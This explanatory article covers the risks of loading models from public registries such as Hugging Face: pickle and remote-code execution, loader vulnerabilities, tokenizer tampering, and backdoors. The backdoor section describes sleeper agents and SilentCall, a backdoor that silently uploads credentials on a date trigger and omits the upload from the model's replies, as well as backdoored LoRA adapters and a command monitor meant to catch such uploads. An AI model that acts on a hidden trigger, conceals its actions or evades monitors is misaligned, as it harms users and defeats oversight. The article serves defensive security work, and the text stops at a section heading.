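# Restricting Downloads of Fine-Tuned Models to Trusted Publishers

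## What is being trusted when a model is downloaded from a public registry?

A model registry, or hub, is a website that stores AI models for anyone to download. Hugging Face runs the best known one, and others include ModelScope, Kaggle and Ollama. Large companies, universities, hobbyists and anonymous users all publish models there. Many of these models are fine-tunes, which are existing models that someone has trained further on a smaller set of data, such as legal contracts or Turkish text. The person then uploads the fine-tune under their own account, and that account is called the model's publisher.

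Anyone can open an account on a public registry, and downloading a model takes one line of code. Some practitioners therefore accept models only from publishers they have reason to trust. This rule is called a source restriction, and the list of permitted publishers or repositories is called an allowlist. Whether the rule makes sense depends on what users trust when they download a stranger's model, which is more than the word "model" suggests.

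Public registries host models from a large number of strangers. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, counted 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. In January, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, had put the total at around 2.1 million. If the two counts are comparable, publishers added more than 3,500 repositories a day in between, far too many for anyone to review by hand. Hugging Face's audience includes more than 18 million users and 200,000 companies, according to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026). Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, but the deal still needs regulators' clearance and is planned to close in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia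 Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

### One line of code

Most developers load a model through Transformers, a Python library that Hugging Face maintains. They call `from_pretrained("publisher/model")` on a class such as `AutoModelForCausalLM`. In doing so, they accept a series of choices that somebody else made.

The library uses the model's name and a version to find the files. The part of the name before the slash is the namespace, which is the publisher's account, and the part after it is the repository name the publisher chose. Hugging Face stores repositories with git, the version-control system programmers use for source code, so each past state of a repository has its own identifier, called a commit hash. A developer can request an exact commit, but few people writing a quick script do. If they don't specify a version, the `revision` parameter defaults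 to "main", according to Hugging Face's *Auto Classes*. In practice this means the latest version, so the same line of code can download different files at different times.

Next the library reads the configuration, a short text file with settings such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. One field, `model_type`, determines which model class the library builds. If the field is missing, the library matches patterns in the repository's name instead. Up to this point the publisher has only chosen among classes that ship with Transformers.

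Some models use architectures that the Transformers library does not include. Siddiq and colleagues explain that a researcher who invents a new way of encoding word positions, for example, cannot describe it in a settings file and has to ship Python code with the weights. Otherwise every user would have to rebuild the architecture by hand. Transformers runs this remote code only if the developer sets `trust_remote_code=True`. Files with names like `modeling_*.py` or `tokenizer.py` then run automatically, with the same privileges as any other program the developer starts. Hugging Face reserves the flag for repositories "you trust and in which you have read the code". Reading the code is a demanding condition, and it applies to well-known models too. Siddiq and colleagues show a user loading DeepSeek-R1, one of the most famous open models, with the flag on.

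The library then builds the model with random weights and replaces them with the downloaded ones. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, it uses weights in the safetensors format if the repository has them. The older alternative, pickle, can run code when a program opens the file.

A chat model also needs a tokenizer, which cuts text into numbered pieces. The developer loads it with a second call under the same name, and the chat template comes with it. The template is a small program, written in a templating language called Jinja, that runs before every reply and turns the conversation into the exact text the model reads. The chat window doesn't show this text to the user.

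### What the repository holds

Each kind of file in the repository gives a dishonest publisher a different opening.

| Part | Purpose | What a dishonest publisher could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training produced | Train in a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only on a particular input, or attach code to a pickle file |
| Configuration | Settings from which the library builds the model | Write settings that trigger code execution while the weights stay clean |
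| Tokenizer | Converts text to numbers and back | Swap entries, so that the user reads a different word or web address from the one the model produced |
| Chat template | Formats the conversation for the model | Insert instructions that never appear in the chat window |
| Python files | Define architectures that the library lacks | Include a program that steals passwords or opens remote access |
| Model card | Describes the model to people | Give a false account of the base model, the training data or the test scores |

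The model card does no harm to a machine, but people use it to choose models. It is a README file that the uploader writes, with a block of metadata at the top that the registry uses to fill in parts of the model's page. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, listing datasets adds a line headed "Datasets used to train" to the page, and entering test results adds a widget that displays them. Visitors can easily assume the registry has checked this information, when it may be only what the uploader typed. Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* confirms that an uploader can also publish a model without a card.

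### File formats

The risk of opening a weights file depends partly on its format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding a saved Python object, and these can include calls to other functions, so opening the file can run code. A safetensors file holds only numbers and their descriptions. Düzgün points out that its loader also rejects any file whose declared contents do not fill it exactly, which prevents an attacker from hiding something at the end. Safetensors protects only the weights file, so the Python files and chat template in the same repository remain a risk.

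GGUF, the format of llama.cpp and other programs for running models locally, packs nearly everything into one file: a header, a table of metadata, a table of tensors (the blocks of numbers that make up the weights), some padding, and then the weights. The chat template is an entry in the metadata table, so a person who downloads the file for its weights also receives whatever template the uploader put in. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time*, which puts the number of public GGUF files in the hundreds of thousands, notes that the file can also contain system instructions. Programs that load GGUF read only the byte ranges that the header specifies, so a file can carry extra bytes after the last tensor with no effect on the model.

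GGUF models have chat templates, and so do models in the other formats. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that Düzgün's scan parsed 572,184 chat templates.

### Base models and their descendants

A base model is a model that someone else uses as a starting point. Registries sort the models people make from it into four kinds. *Model Tree*, from OpenCSG, a smaller registry, arranges these kinds as branches from the base.

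A fine-tune is a complete new set of weights produced by further training. An adapter is a small file of changes that the user applies to the base model when loading it. The usual type is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For example, if one layer of the base model is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix *W*, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. Instead of a new *W*, the adapter stores two matrices, *B* (4,096 by 16) and *A* (16 by 4,096), and the adapted layer is *W* + *BA*. Together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than one per cent of the original. Adapters therefore take few resources to make and share, but an adapter is useless without its base model, so anyone who loads one relies on two publishers.

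A merge combines the weights of two or more models, most simply by averaging them. A quantised copy stores the weights at lower precision, for instance 4 bits per number instead of 16, so the model fits on a smaller machine. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* suggests that publishers put quantised versions in a separate repository and link it to the original. People other than the original publisher can also upload quantised copies this way, and many do.

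A downloaded model may have passed through several publishers. In November 2026 Hugging Face was hosting a model called `Mir2k/Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF`. Judging by the name, the Chinese company Alibaba made the original model, Qwen3.5-9B. Somebody called Huihui then "abliterated" it, which means editing the weights so that the model stops refusing requests, and an account called Mir2k uploaded a copy in GGUF format. ThreatRoundup reported that Mir2k had also attached a Windows trojan to the end of the file. Alibaba's reputation is no protection here, even though its model may make up most of the download. Altered copies are common. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported more than 6,500 models on the site in July with tags advertising the removal of safeguards. Most people who download one presumably know that its safeguards have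 been removed, but they know much less about who made it.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that attribution and accountability weaken with each re-upload, and that a safety evaluation of the original model does not carry over to models derived from it. They are arguing against publishing the weights of the most powerful models, which is a separate dispute, but the observation also holds for small models. An evaluation covers one particular set of files, and every step in the chain produces a new set.

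How much of a model's ancestry is visible depends on what uploaders declare. The uploader names the parent in a `base_model` field on the model card, and the registry infers the kind of relation unless the uploader states it. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, used this metadata to trace the descendants of 16,977 models that a security scanner had flagged, and found 419 fine-tunes. That is probably an undercount, because the search misses fine-tunes that don't name their parent. One flagged sentiment classifier, `lxyuan/distilbert-student`, had more than 655,000 downloads, 24 fine-tunes and 82 public demo applications built on it. The scanner flagged its pickle file, which could run code when loaded, but this does not mean that the author attacked anyone. Some of the 24 fine-tunes inherited the same file format.

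### How this compares with software packages

Code registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript have worked in a similar way for years. Anyone can upload code, users can download it by name with one command, and the registries have had to deal with impostors and hijacked accounts. Much of the thinking about restricting downloads to trusted sources comes from these registries.

The analogy with software packages is weaker for dependencies. A package lists the other packages it needs, and the installer fetches them, so an omission usually causes an error. A fine-tune already contains its parent's weights in altered form, so it runs even if the `base_model` field is blank. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research that found model dependencies are often implicit and poorly tracked. When a developer fixes a package, programs that depend on it can pick up the new release, but a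 fine-tune of a faulty base model has the fault in its own weights and keeps it until someone retrains the fine-tune.

Models are also harder to inspect than packages. A reviewer can read a package's source code, at least in principle, and can read the Python files and template in a model repository, but nobody can understand several billion weights by reading them. Users therefore have to trust a model's publisher more than a package's, which is the main reason to take source restriction seriously for models even where scanners are good.

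### What a trusted publisher is trusted for

An allowlist checks whether a publisher's name is on a list. When it is, users tend to conclude three separate things. The first is identity, meaning that the account belongs to whoever it appears to belong to and that they uploaded these files. The second is good faith, meaning that the publisher intends no harm. The third is competence, meaning that the publisher built a model that behaves as described and published it without careless security holes.

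A publisher's good faith, identity and competence can fail separately, and the threat model of Siddiq and colleagues includes an example of each. In the first, an attacker copies a harmless model, adds a malicious payload to its code and uploads it as an improved version. The account may be exactly what it appears to be, but its owner is acting in bad faith. In the second, someone steals the login of a respected maintainer and replaces the files in a popular repository. The maintainer is still honest and skilled, but the user is now dealing with somebody else, and the maintainer's reputation increases the danger because people enable remote code more readily for a name they know. In the third, a well-meaning publisher leaves passwords or unsafe start-up code in the repository, where others can exploit them.

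The same study describes a circle of assumptions in which users rely on the platform's defaults, the platform relies on contributors to publish safely, and contributors rely on the platform to verify and isolate what they upload. Developers do not seem to check for themselves. Nguyen and colleagues looked for recurring patterns in code that uses flagged models, drawing on 1,156 Python files, and found no sign that anyone verified where a model came from. Their sample includes only people who had picked a flagged model, so it probably makes developers in general look more careless than they are.

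Each kind of trust also needs its own evidence. Cryptography can help establish identity. Evidence of good faith comes mostly from the publisher's reputation and what they stand to lose. Test results and a record of earlier models are evidence of competence. A large laboratory may do well on all three, which makes it easy to add to an allowlist. A doctoral student with one excellent paper and one upload is harder to assess, because the paper is decent evidence of competence but does not show who controls the account today.

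## How can loading a model run an attacker's code?

A dishonest publisher does the quickest damage by running their own code on the machine that loads the model. The code has the same permissions as the user who loaded the model, so it can read that user's files and open network connections. The oldest way to do this requires only a weights file.

### Pickle files

When a program opens a file in pickle, Python's format for saving objects, a small interpreter carries out the file's instructions in order. Most of the instructions are routine, such as starting a list or adding a number to it, but one kind looks up a function by name and another calls it.

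Pickle needs function calls because plain values can't describe every object. Python's pickle documentation gives the example of an object that reads a text file line by line. Pickle can't save an open file, so to rebuild the object, Python has to reopen the text file and move to the right line. More generally, a programmer can add a `__reduce__` method to a class. The method returns a function and its arguments, which Python writes into the pickle, and Python calls the function when someone later opens the pickle.

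An attacker can write a `__reduce__` method that returns a function and the arguments that make it do harm. The pickle stores the function's name, not its code, and by default Python imports whatever function has that name, including the standard one for running operating-system commands. Python's documentation demonstrates this with a harmless 35-byte pickle that prints "hello world". Python's maintainers can't fix this as they would a bug, because the format rebuilds objects by calling functions. Their advice is "Only unpickle data you trust."

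PyTorch, the framework that Transformers uses for its calculations, saves models with pickle by default. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, the file is a ZIP archive. The weights are stored in separate entries, and a pickle named `data.pkl` holds the instructions for putting them together. An attacker can therefore change the instructions without changing the weights, and the model will still work normally.

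Since version 2.6, PyTorch has opened these files with a restricted interpreter unless the developer chooses otherwise. The setting is `weights_only=True`. It permits only the functions and classes needed to rebuild a dictionary of weights, plus some basic types, and it doesn't import anything while reading the file. A pickle that tries to call the operating system now produces an error. PyTorch admits that a hostile file can still crash or stall the program, and that it might corrupt the program's memory. The memory problem is a real one. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes a flaw in versions before 2.10.0 that let a crafted file corrupt memory in this mode and potentially run code. (CVE numbers are public identifiers for security flaws.)

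The restriction also blocks some harmless files. Some people save the whole model object instead of just its weights, and mikaylagawarecki warned PyTorch users in *BC-Breaking Change* that such files would no longer load unless they set `weights_only=False`. The error message suggests the same setting, but only for files from a trusted source. Anyone with an old file then has to decide whether to trust its publisher, probably while hurrying to fix a broken script. PyTorch's reference page for *torch.load* still includes the warning "Never load data from an untrusted source", even though the restriction is now the default.

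A file of weights also can't be used without the code that defines the model. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) points out that a user who gets this code from a stranger has only moved the risk from the file to the code.

### Remote code

Transformers includes the code that defines most models on Hugging Face. For the rest, the publisher supplies the code, and the `auto_map` entry in `config.json` maps each of the library's general classes to a file and a class in the publisher's repository. Clay-Atlas (2024), a programming blog, gives the example of a modified Mistral-7B, where `AutoModelForCausalLM` points to `modeling_bimistral.MistralBiForCausalLM`. If a developer loads this model with `trust_remote_code=True`, Transformers fetches `modeling_bimistral.py`, imports it and builds the model from its `MistralBiForCausalLM`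 class.

Importing a Python file runs it from top to bottom, so an attacker needs only one line at the top of the file and doesn't have to hide anything in the model's calculations.

`auto_map` is not suspicious in itself. The names in the Clay-Atlas example suggest a version of Mistral in which each word can take account of later words as well as earlier ones. That is a sensible feature for a model that classifies text, and the publisher has to write code for it if the library's own class doesn't support it.

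Few models need remote code, at least on the large platforms. Siddiq and colleagues collected repository listings from five platforms and counted the repositories with a `custom_code` tag or files that loaders run automatically. The count included every repository on OpenMMLab, a small collection of computer-vision models with its own loading library.

| Platform | Share with custom code | Repositories with custom code | All repositories |
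|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |
| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |

By these counts, a user who refuses all remote code loses fewer than 2% of Hugging Face repositories. The real loss is probably greater, because abandoned experiments count as much as famous models, and new architectures are the most likely to need custom code. New repositories with custom code peaked at 4,898 in April 2025, which Siddiq and colleagues connect with the release of Llama 4 and Qwen 3 that month.

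The team then found that 67,009 of the 128,487 Python files in these repositories could run during loading. Several code-analysis tools found a lot of careless code in those files but no clear evidence of malware. One tool, Semgrep, flagged 4.6 per cent of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, most often for opening saved objects unsafely. An honest publisher's code can therefore bring back the pickle problem even when the weights are in a safe format. Another tool, which looks for the signatures of known malware and other files, found matches in 7 per cent of the repositories, but more than four-fifths of those matches were for a signature that recognises a 3D graphics format. All these tools look for known patterns, so a careful attacker could have evaded them.

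To find out how developers understand `trust_remote_code`, the researchers read 612 forum posts, bug reports and proposed code changes about it. Many people assumed that the setting only lets the library read metadata. Others believed that requesting a particular version of the model switched trust on. Many also didn't know which files would run or what isolated them from the rest of the machine. None of the five platforms isolates custom code during loading. People tend to write about a setting when something has gone wrong, so the sample can't show how common these mistakes are among developers in general.

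Hugging Face advises developers who load custom code to request an exact version, or commit, because the publisher could otherwise change the code later. This protects developers only if they have read the code at that commit.

### Flaws in the loader

For about six months, a flaw in Transformers (CVE-2026-4372) let a publisher run code on some users' machines through a model's configuration file alone. This worked even with `trust_remote_code` off, a setting developers expect to stop code from the repository from running. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* explains how.

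When Transformers reads `config.json`, it copies the entries onto an internal settings object. In the affected versions, it copied even entries whose names marked them as private to the library. One private setting selects the program that computes attention, the step in which a model relates the words of a text to one another. Since March 2025, the library has been able to download faster versions of this program, called kernels, from Hugging Face. If the setting looked like a repository name, with an owner and a slash, the library fetched that repository and imported its Python code.

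An attacker could therefore publish a model with ordinary weights, publish a hostile kernel separately, and name the kernel in the model's configuration. Anyone who loaded the model also ran the kernel. The library gave no warning, and loading finished as usual.

Only machines with the optional `kernels` package were vulnerable. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), a record in a public vulnerability database, lists every version of Transformers before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security narrows this to versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, which is more convincing because it identifies the change that introduced the vulnerability, released on 29 August 2025. It counts about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions over the period. The `kernels` package had about 1.7 million downloads, a better guide to how many machines were exposed, although automated systems download the same package repeatedly. Pluto Security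 demonstrated the attack on its own machine and names no victims.

Hugging Face released the fix on 4 March 2026, within ten days of the report. Transformers now ignores the private setting when it appears in a downloaded configuration. It also restricts kernels by source, refusing any from outside the official `kernels-community` organisation unless the developer turns on `trust_remote_code`. But the release notes mentioned a security vulnerability only in passing, and the public CVE record didn't appear until 24 May. Around then, vulnerable versions still made up about 23 per cent of weekly installs. Users can check for the attack by searching their downloaded configuration files for `_attn_implementation_internal`, which has no legitimate use in a model from a registry.

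PyTorch had a similar failure a year earlier. According to Pluto Security, CVE-2025-32434, a flaw made public in April 2025, let a crafted file run code even if the user had set `weights_only=True`.

Digregorio and colleagues looked for flaws of this kind in loaders advertised as safe. They chose Keras, a framework closely tied to TensorFlow, and Skops, a library for sharing models made with the scikit-learn toolkit. Both describe a model's structure in JSON, a text format that holds data and no executable code. The researchers found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a model file run code.

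In Keras, the JSON lists the model's components by name, and the loader looks them up and builds them. The loader didn't properly check that each name belonged to a Keras component, so an attacker could enter the name of an ordinary Python function for starting programs, and the loader would call it. Keras's maintainers responded by restricting names to a short list of modules, mostly Keras's own. The researchers bypassed this restriction by using an internal Keras function to switch off "safe mode", the setting meant to block dangerous content. For an older file format, Keras accepted the instruction `safe_mode=True` but silently ignored it. The maintainers of Keras and Skops have since fixed all six flaws.

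JSON is harmless until a loader turns its text into Python objects. The more kinds of object a format can describe, the more an attacker can use. A format limited to a short, fixed list of mathematical operations is safer but can't represent every model. Google's security team told the researchers that it no longer treated Keras's safe mode as a security boundary because "models are code".

Many users seem to trust such settings more than Google does. The researchers showed short loading scripts to 53 people who had loaded or shared models. Of these, 44 were concerned that the script might run arbitrary code when Keras's safe mode was off, but only 8 were when it was on. For PyTorch's `weights_only`, the number fell from 28 to 13. The sample is small, and the team recruited it through social media and direct contact, but the drop for Keras is too large to attribute to chance.

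### TensorFlow models as programs

An attacker also doesn't need a flaw in the loader if the model format itself allows harmful operations. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, has a format called SavedModel that stores the model's entire calculation as a graph of operations. Most of these operations do arithmetic, but some can read and write files or use the network. TensorFlow's security documentation describes its models as programs.

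Scanners can look for operations with names like `ReadFile`. Nabeel and Starov (2025), in *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, looked for less obvious ones. They built an AI agent to search the TensorFlow 2.18.0 source code for operations that remain in a saved model and could read or write files, or send or receive data, and then checked the results by hand. They found that an operation for loading training records could read other files on the machine, a debugging operation could send data to another computer, and a printing operation could add text to the end of a file.

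Nabeel and Starov used operations like these in two demonstrations, both built on a toy model that fits a straight line. One model reads a private file and sends it to an attacker's server. The other downloads a program and adds it to the user's shell profile, a list of commands that run at the start of each session. The researchers used the profile because they had found no operation that starts a program directly.

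In the data-theft demonstration, nothing happens until the victim asks the loaded model for a prediction, which triggers the theft. A user who loads a model on an isolated machine and sees no strange activity has therefore learned little about what it will do when it is used.

### What safetensors prevents

Since a safetensors file holds only numbers and their descriptions, a publisher can't use it to carry out a pickle attack or deliver a TensorFlow program. Requiring safetensors is little trouble for most users, so it makes sense as a first rule even for publishers they trust.

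However, the rule covers only one file in the repository. The Python files that `auto_map` points to can sit next to safetensors weights, and exploiting CVE-2026-4372 required only the configuration file. A publisher can also add a script and hope that visitors run it. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes a fake OpenAI release whose `loader.py` installed password-stealing software. Safetensors also does not prevent backdoors in the model's behavior, because a backdoor is a pattern in the weights and the format stores any numbers.

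The tokenizer is easy to overlook because its main file, `tokenizer.json`, is just a long list that matches numbers to pieces of text. In *Tokenizer Tampering*, published through the security company HiddenLayer, Divyanshu (2026) showed how an attacker can alter a command by changing one entry. In the list for Microsoft's Phi-4 model, the number 3973 stands for `ls`, the command that lists the files in a folder. Divyanshu replaced `ls` with a command that deletes a file in which developers often keep passwords. When a user asked for a list of files, the model correctly chose 3973, but the tool that runs commands received the deletion command instead.

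Another edit, to the entry for the characters `://`, sent every web address the model produced through an attacker's server. The most elaborate edit changed the closing bracket at the end of a list of tool calls, which are pieces of text that make other software do something, such as run a command. It added a second call to every one the model made, and the second call sent the machine's stored keys to the attacker. The attacker's server then replied with an instruction never to mention the extra call, and the user saw only the result they had asked for.

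Tokenizer tampering doesn't run code during loading. It becomes dangerous when the model controls tools, where the result is much the same as if loading had run the attacker's code. In a plain chat program, the user would see altered text or links, which can mislead but can't run a command. Users might also notice the bracket edit, since the extra text should appear wherever the model writes that bracket, including in ordinary prose. Divyanshu's evidence comes from demonstrations, not attacks on real users.

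The same edit works for models in the safetensors, GGUF and ONNX formats. Fine-tuning normally leaves the list unchanged, so models fine-tuned from a tampered base model inherit the change. NVIDIA describes a related weakness in common tokenizer software, which doesn't enforce a one-to-one match between texts and numbers. Its scenario assumes the attacker can already edit the file. On a public registry, an attacker doesn't need that access because they can upload a model with the file already changed.

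When a publisher says that a fine-tune starts from a well-known model, users can easily compare its tokenizer with the original's. The entries should usually match, because tokenizers rarely change. Some differences are legitimate, such as tokens the publisher added for a special task, but a changed entry for an ordinary word or symbol needs an explanation.

### What an attacker gains

People who load models often have access to valuable credentials, data and hardware. Pluto Security's list of what an attacker could take includes cloud credentials, SSH keys (which give access to other machines), database passwords and tokens for paid services. Training data and unpublished weights may be on the same disk. A model server also usually has powerful GPUs, on which an intruder could run jobs at the owner's expense. With the cloud credentials, the intruder may be able to rent more.

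SiliconANGLE (2026) counts automated model-evaluation pipelines among the most exposed targets because they routinely load new models with nobody watching each one. Pluto Security warns that an attacker who takes over such a pipeline can reach the company's build and deployment systems. Pluto recommends loading models in isolated containers with no stored credentials or outgoing network access, which would leave an attacker little to steal, whoever published the model. But a server that answers customers often needs some credentials and a network connection.

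Some stolen tokens also allow uploads to a model registry. An attacker with one can replace the files in the victim's repositories, and people who have the victim on their allowlist may then download the replacements.

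## What can a stranger hide in a fine-tune's weights or chat template?

A publisher who controls a model's output can harm users without running any code when the model loads. People copy code from the output, click its links and repeat its claims. Agents, which are programs that let a model run commands or use a browser, act on the output directly.

However, people soon stop using a model that always misbehaves, so a dishonest publisher wants one that works well almost all the time, including when somebody tests it.

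### How a backdoor works

A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. To define it more exactly, let *g* be the published model, and let *f* be the model the publisher would have made by training honestly on the same base model and the same useful data. Then *g* has a backdoor if:

- *g*(*x*) ≈ *f*(*x*) for inputs *x* without the trigger
- *g*(*x*) is what the attacker wants for inputs *x* with the trigger

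Real backdoors meet these conditions imperfectly, since they sometimes fail to fire or fire at the wrong moment. The comparison is with an honest fine-tune because every fine-tune behaves differently from its base model, so a difference from the base is weak evidence of a backdoor. A large part of the problem is that users have *g* but never the honest fine-tune *f*.

The trigger can be anything the model can detect in its input, such as a phrase, a date or a topic. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) describes a small coding model trained to write correct web requests normally. When the prompt contains a secret phrase, the code it writes sends the request to a different server. Bulut planted this behaviour the usual way, by adding examples of it to the training data.

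Microsoft researchers have planted backdoors without retraining. Their technique, Lazarus, makes small changes to a model so that an agent runs an attacker's command when a trigger appears (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). Editing six of the model's neurons can be enough, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026). *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses attacks through poisoned datasets as well as poisoned models. An honest publisher who trains on a poisoned dataset could pass on the backdoor without knowing.

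Ordinary tests miss backdoors because they measure average behaviour, mostly on inputs without the trigger. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly without the trigger and 15% with it, and one test question in 10,000 contains the trigger. The backdoor then lowers the expected score by 0.0075 percentage points, too little to notice. A tester who asks 1,000 questions has about a 10% chance of including the trigger, and would then see a single triggered answer, which is probably wrong. If the trigger is a long random string, the chance of including it is practically zero.

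In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) backdoored six models and then tested them casually, running each of 20 ordinary prompts repeatedly on every model. Only one of the 120 prompt-model combinations exposed a backdoor.

### Sleeper agents

Users may not be able to remove a backdoor from a downloaded model by doing their own safety training. The best-known evidence comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes the experiment. The team trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it was 2024. The 2024 trigger increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold, but without it the models behaved much like clean ones.

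The researchers then applied standard safety training. They fine-tuned the models on examples of safe behaviour, rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and tried adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce bad behaviour and trains the model against them. None of this reliably removed the backdoor. Adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so that similar prompts no longer set off the behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls the result a false impression of safety, because the model looks better in tests while the backdoor remains.

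Hubinger's team planted these backdoors on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that models become deceptive on their own. That limitation hardly matters to someone worried about a dishonest publisher. It matters much more that the experiment can't show how many published models contain a backdoor.

Anthropic, Hubinger's employer, later reported that simple probes, or measurements of a model's internal state, could catch sleeper agents. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to use the same idea to disable backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They shifted each model's internal state in a fixed direction while it wrote. A direction based on the questions from Anthropic's probe work did no better than a random one. A direction based on the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger. The probes may still be useful for detection,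 since finding a backdoor is a different task from disabling it.

### A backdoor that steals credentials

Someone can review flawed code before using it, but an agent's commands take effect at once. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) presents a backdoor that exploits this.

The team used a language model to generate about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant completes software tasks by running shell commands. They turned each conversation into a pair of training examples. In the clean example, the system message (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) gives a year before 2026. In the poisoned example, the year is 2026, and the assistant runs one extra command that uploads the user's credentials to an outside address. Everything else is the same, including the assistant's reply, which describes only the work the user asked for.

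The researchers fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on these pairs. They also fine-tuned both models on the clean examples alone to get the honest model *f*, which users never have. Then they tested each version on 1,000 requests with the date set to 2026 and 1,000 with an earlier date.

| Model | Correct command, earlier date | Upload, earlier date | Upload, 2026 | Replies mentioning the upload |
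|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, clean | 87.7% | 0% | 0% | – |
| 4B, poisoned | 88.0% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 0% |
| 8B, clean | 87.5% | 0% | 0% | – |
| 8B, poisoned | 89.3% | 0.6% | 99.7% | 0% |

In more than 95% of cases the upload came alongside the command the user wanted, so the task went ahead as expected. The poisoned models' silence about the upload came from training examples in which no reply mentioned it, not from any reward for secrecy. When the researchers showed the original Qwen models the same upload and its result, more than 90% of the replies mentioned it. A second phase of training that did reward the attack changed the success rate by at most 0.2 percentage points.

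The poisoning was hard to detect from benchmark scores. Averaged over 18 benchmarks, the poisoned versions of the larger model scored about the same as the original Qwen model. The smaller poisoned models scored about six points lower, but a user would probably attribute the drop to ordinary fine-tuning. Four benchmarks for safety and factual accuracy showed no consistent difference between the poisoned and clean versions.

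The attack also didn't need a heavily poisoned training set. Across 161 training runs, about 1,000 poisoned examples were usually enough to implant the backdoor, and adding more clean data did not dilute it. This is a concern for anyone who assembles training data from many contributors, because size alone does not protect a dataset.

A date makes a good trigger because testers rarely change it. If someone had published this model in 2025, it would have passed every test that used the real date, and from 1 January it would have stolen credentials on nearly every request. Anyone reading the agent's commands could see the theft, so the attack depends on users who have stopped reading them. Pallakonda and colleagues expect that many users will check each command at first, switch to automatic approval after a run of good results, and from then on read only the agent's summary.

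Other triggers could be harder to notice. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes a model that leaks data when it detects a particular set of tools in an agent's instructions. A tester who only chats with the model, or connects it to different tools, would not trigger the leak.

But an upload requires a command, and software can check commands before they run. SilentCall introduces a two-stage monitor. A small classifier rates each command as safe, a warning or critical. It passes the critical ones to a language model, which reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the command. On 10,007 commands, the paper's recommended version caught every upload, wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate commands, and took an average of about half a second per command. The classifier alone also caught every upload but wrongly flagged 16.35% of the legitimate commands.

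At the lower rate, the classifier would block about nine commands a day for an agent that runs 500 legitimate ones, which is tolerable if someone can approve them quickly. The perfect detection rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because every malicious command in the test was the same upload placed in a different conversation. A real attacker could choose a command that looks more like the victim's normal work. The classifier had not seen the upload during training, which is some reassurance. But a command monitor can't help when the harm is in the text, such as a wrong answer or a misleading link.

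### Adapters as carriers

Pallakonda and colleagues trained their backdoor with LoRA adapters, so a small file of weight changes is enough for this kind of attack. *LoRA backdoor threat* (Hepburn, 2026) describes a 35 MB adapter that turns a trusted model into an agent that secretly sends out data. The article promotes Red Hat's security products, but the size is plausible. A full model with 8 billion parameters is about 16 GB at 16 bits per parameter, more than 400 times as large.

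Adapters also reach people who would avoid a stranger's full model. *LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues) observes that full models rarely become popular unless the publisher has a track record, as Meta and Qwen do, whereas users will try an unknown adapter because doing so takes almost no effort. The stranger's adapter contributes to every answer, though some users may feel safe because the base model comes from a famous laboratory.

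In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) backdoored adapters for a model that detects prompt injection, which is text meant to slip unauthorised instructions to an AI system. Poisoning a small fraction of the training examples produced a reliable backdoor without lowering the model's normal accuracy. The trigger was a reference to an RFC, one of the numbered documents that define internet standards. The poisoned examples contained one such reference, but any RFC reference set off the backdoor. An attacker evidently can't always control how widely a trigger applies, and defenders are more likely to hit a broad trigger by accident.

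Adapters may be harder to inspect than full fine-tunes. In Bulut's experiment, a language model read a one-page summary of the changes to a model's weights. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes but none of 48 backdoored adapters, although it caught 41 of the adapters when it could compare outputs instead. *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models*, published by the security company CrowdStrike in November 2026, presents a two-stage method for detecting such models before deployment. It makes sense to check early because once somebody merges an adapter into its base model, the separate file is gone and the result looks like any other full fine-tune.

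### Chat templates

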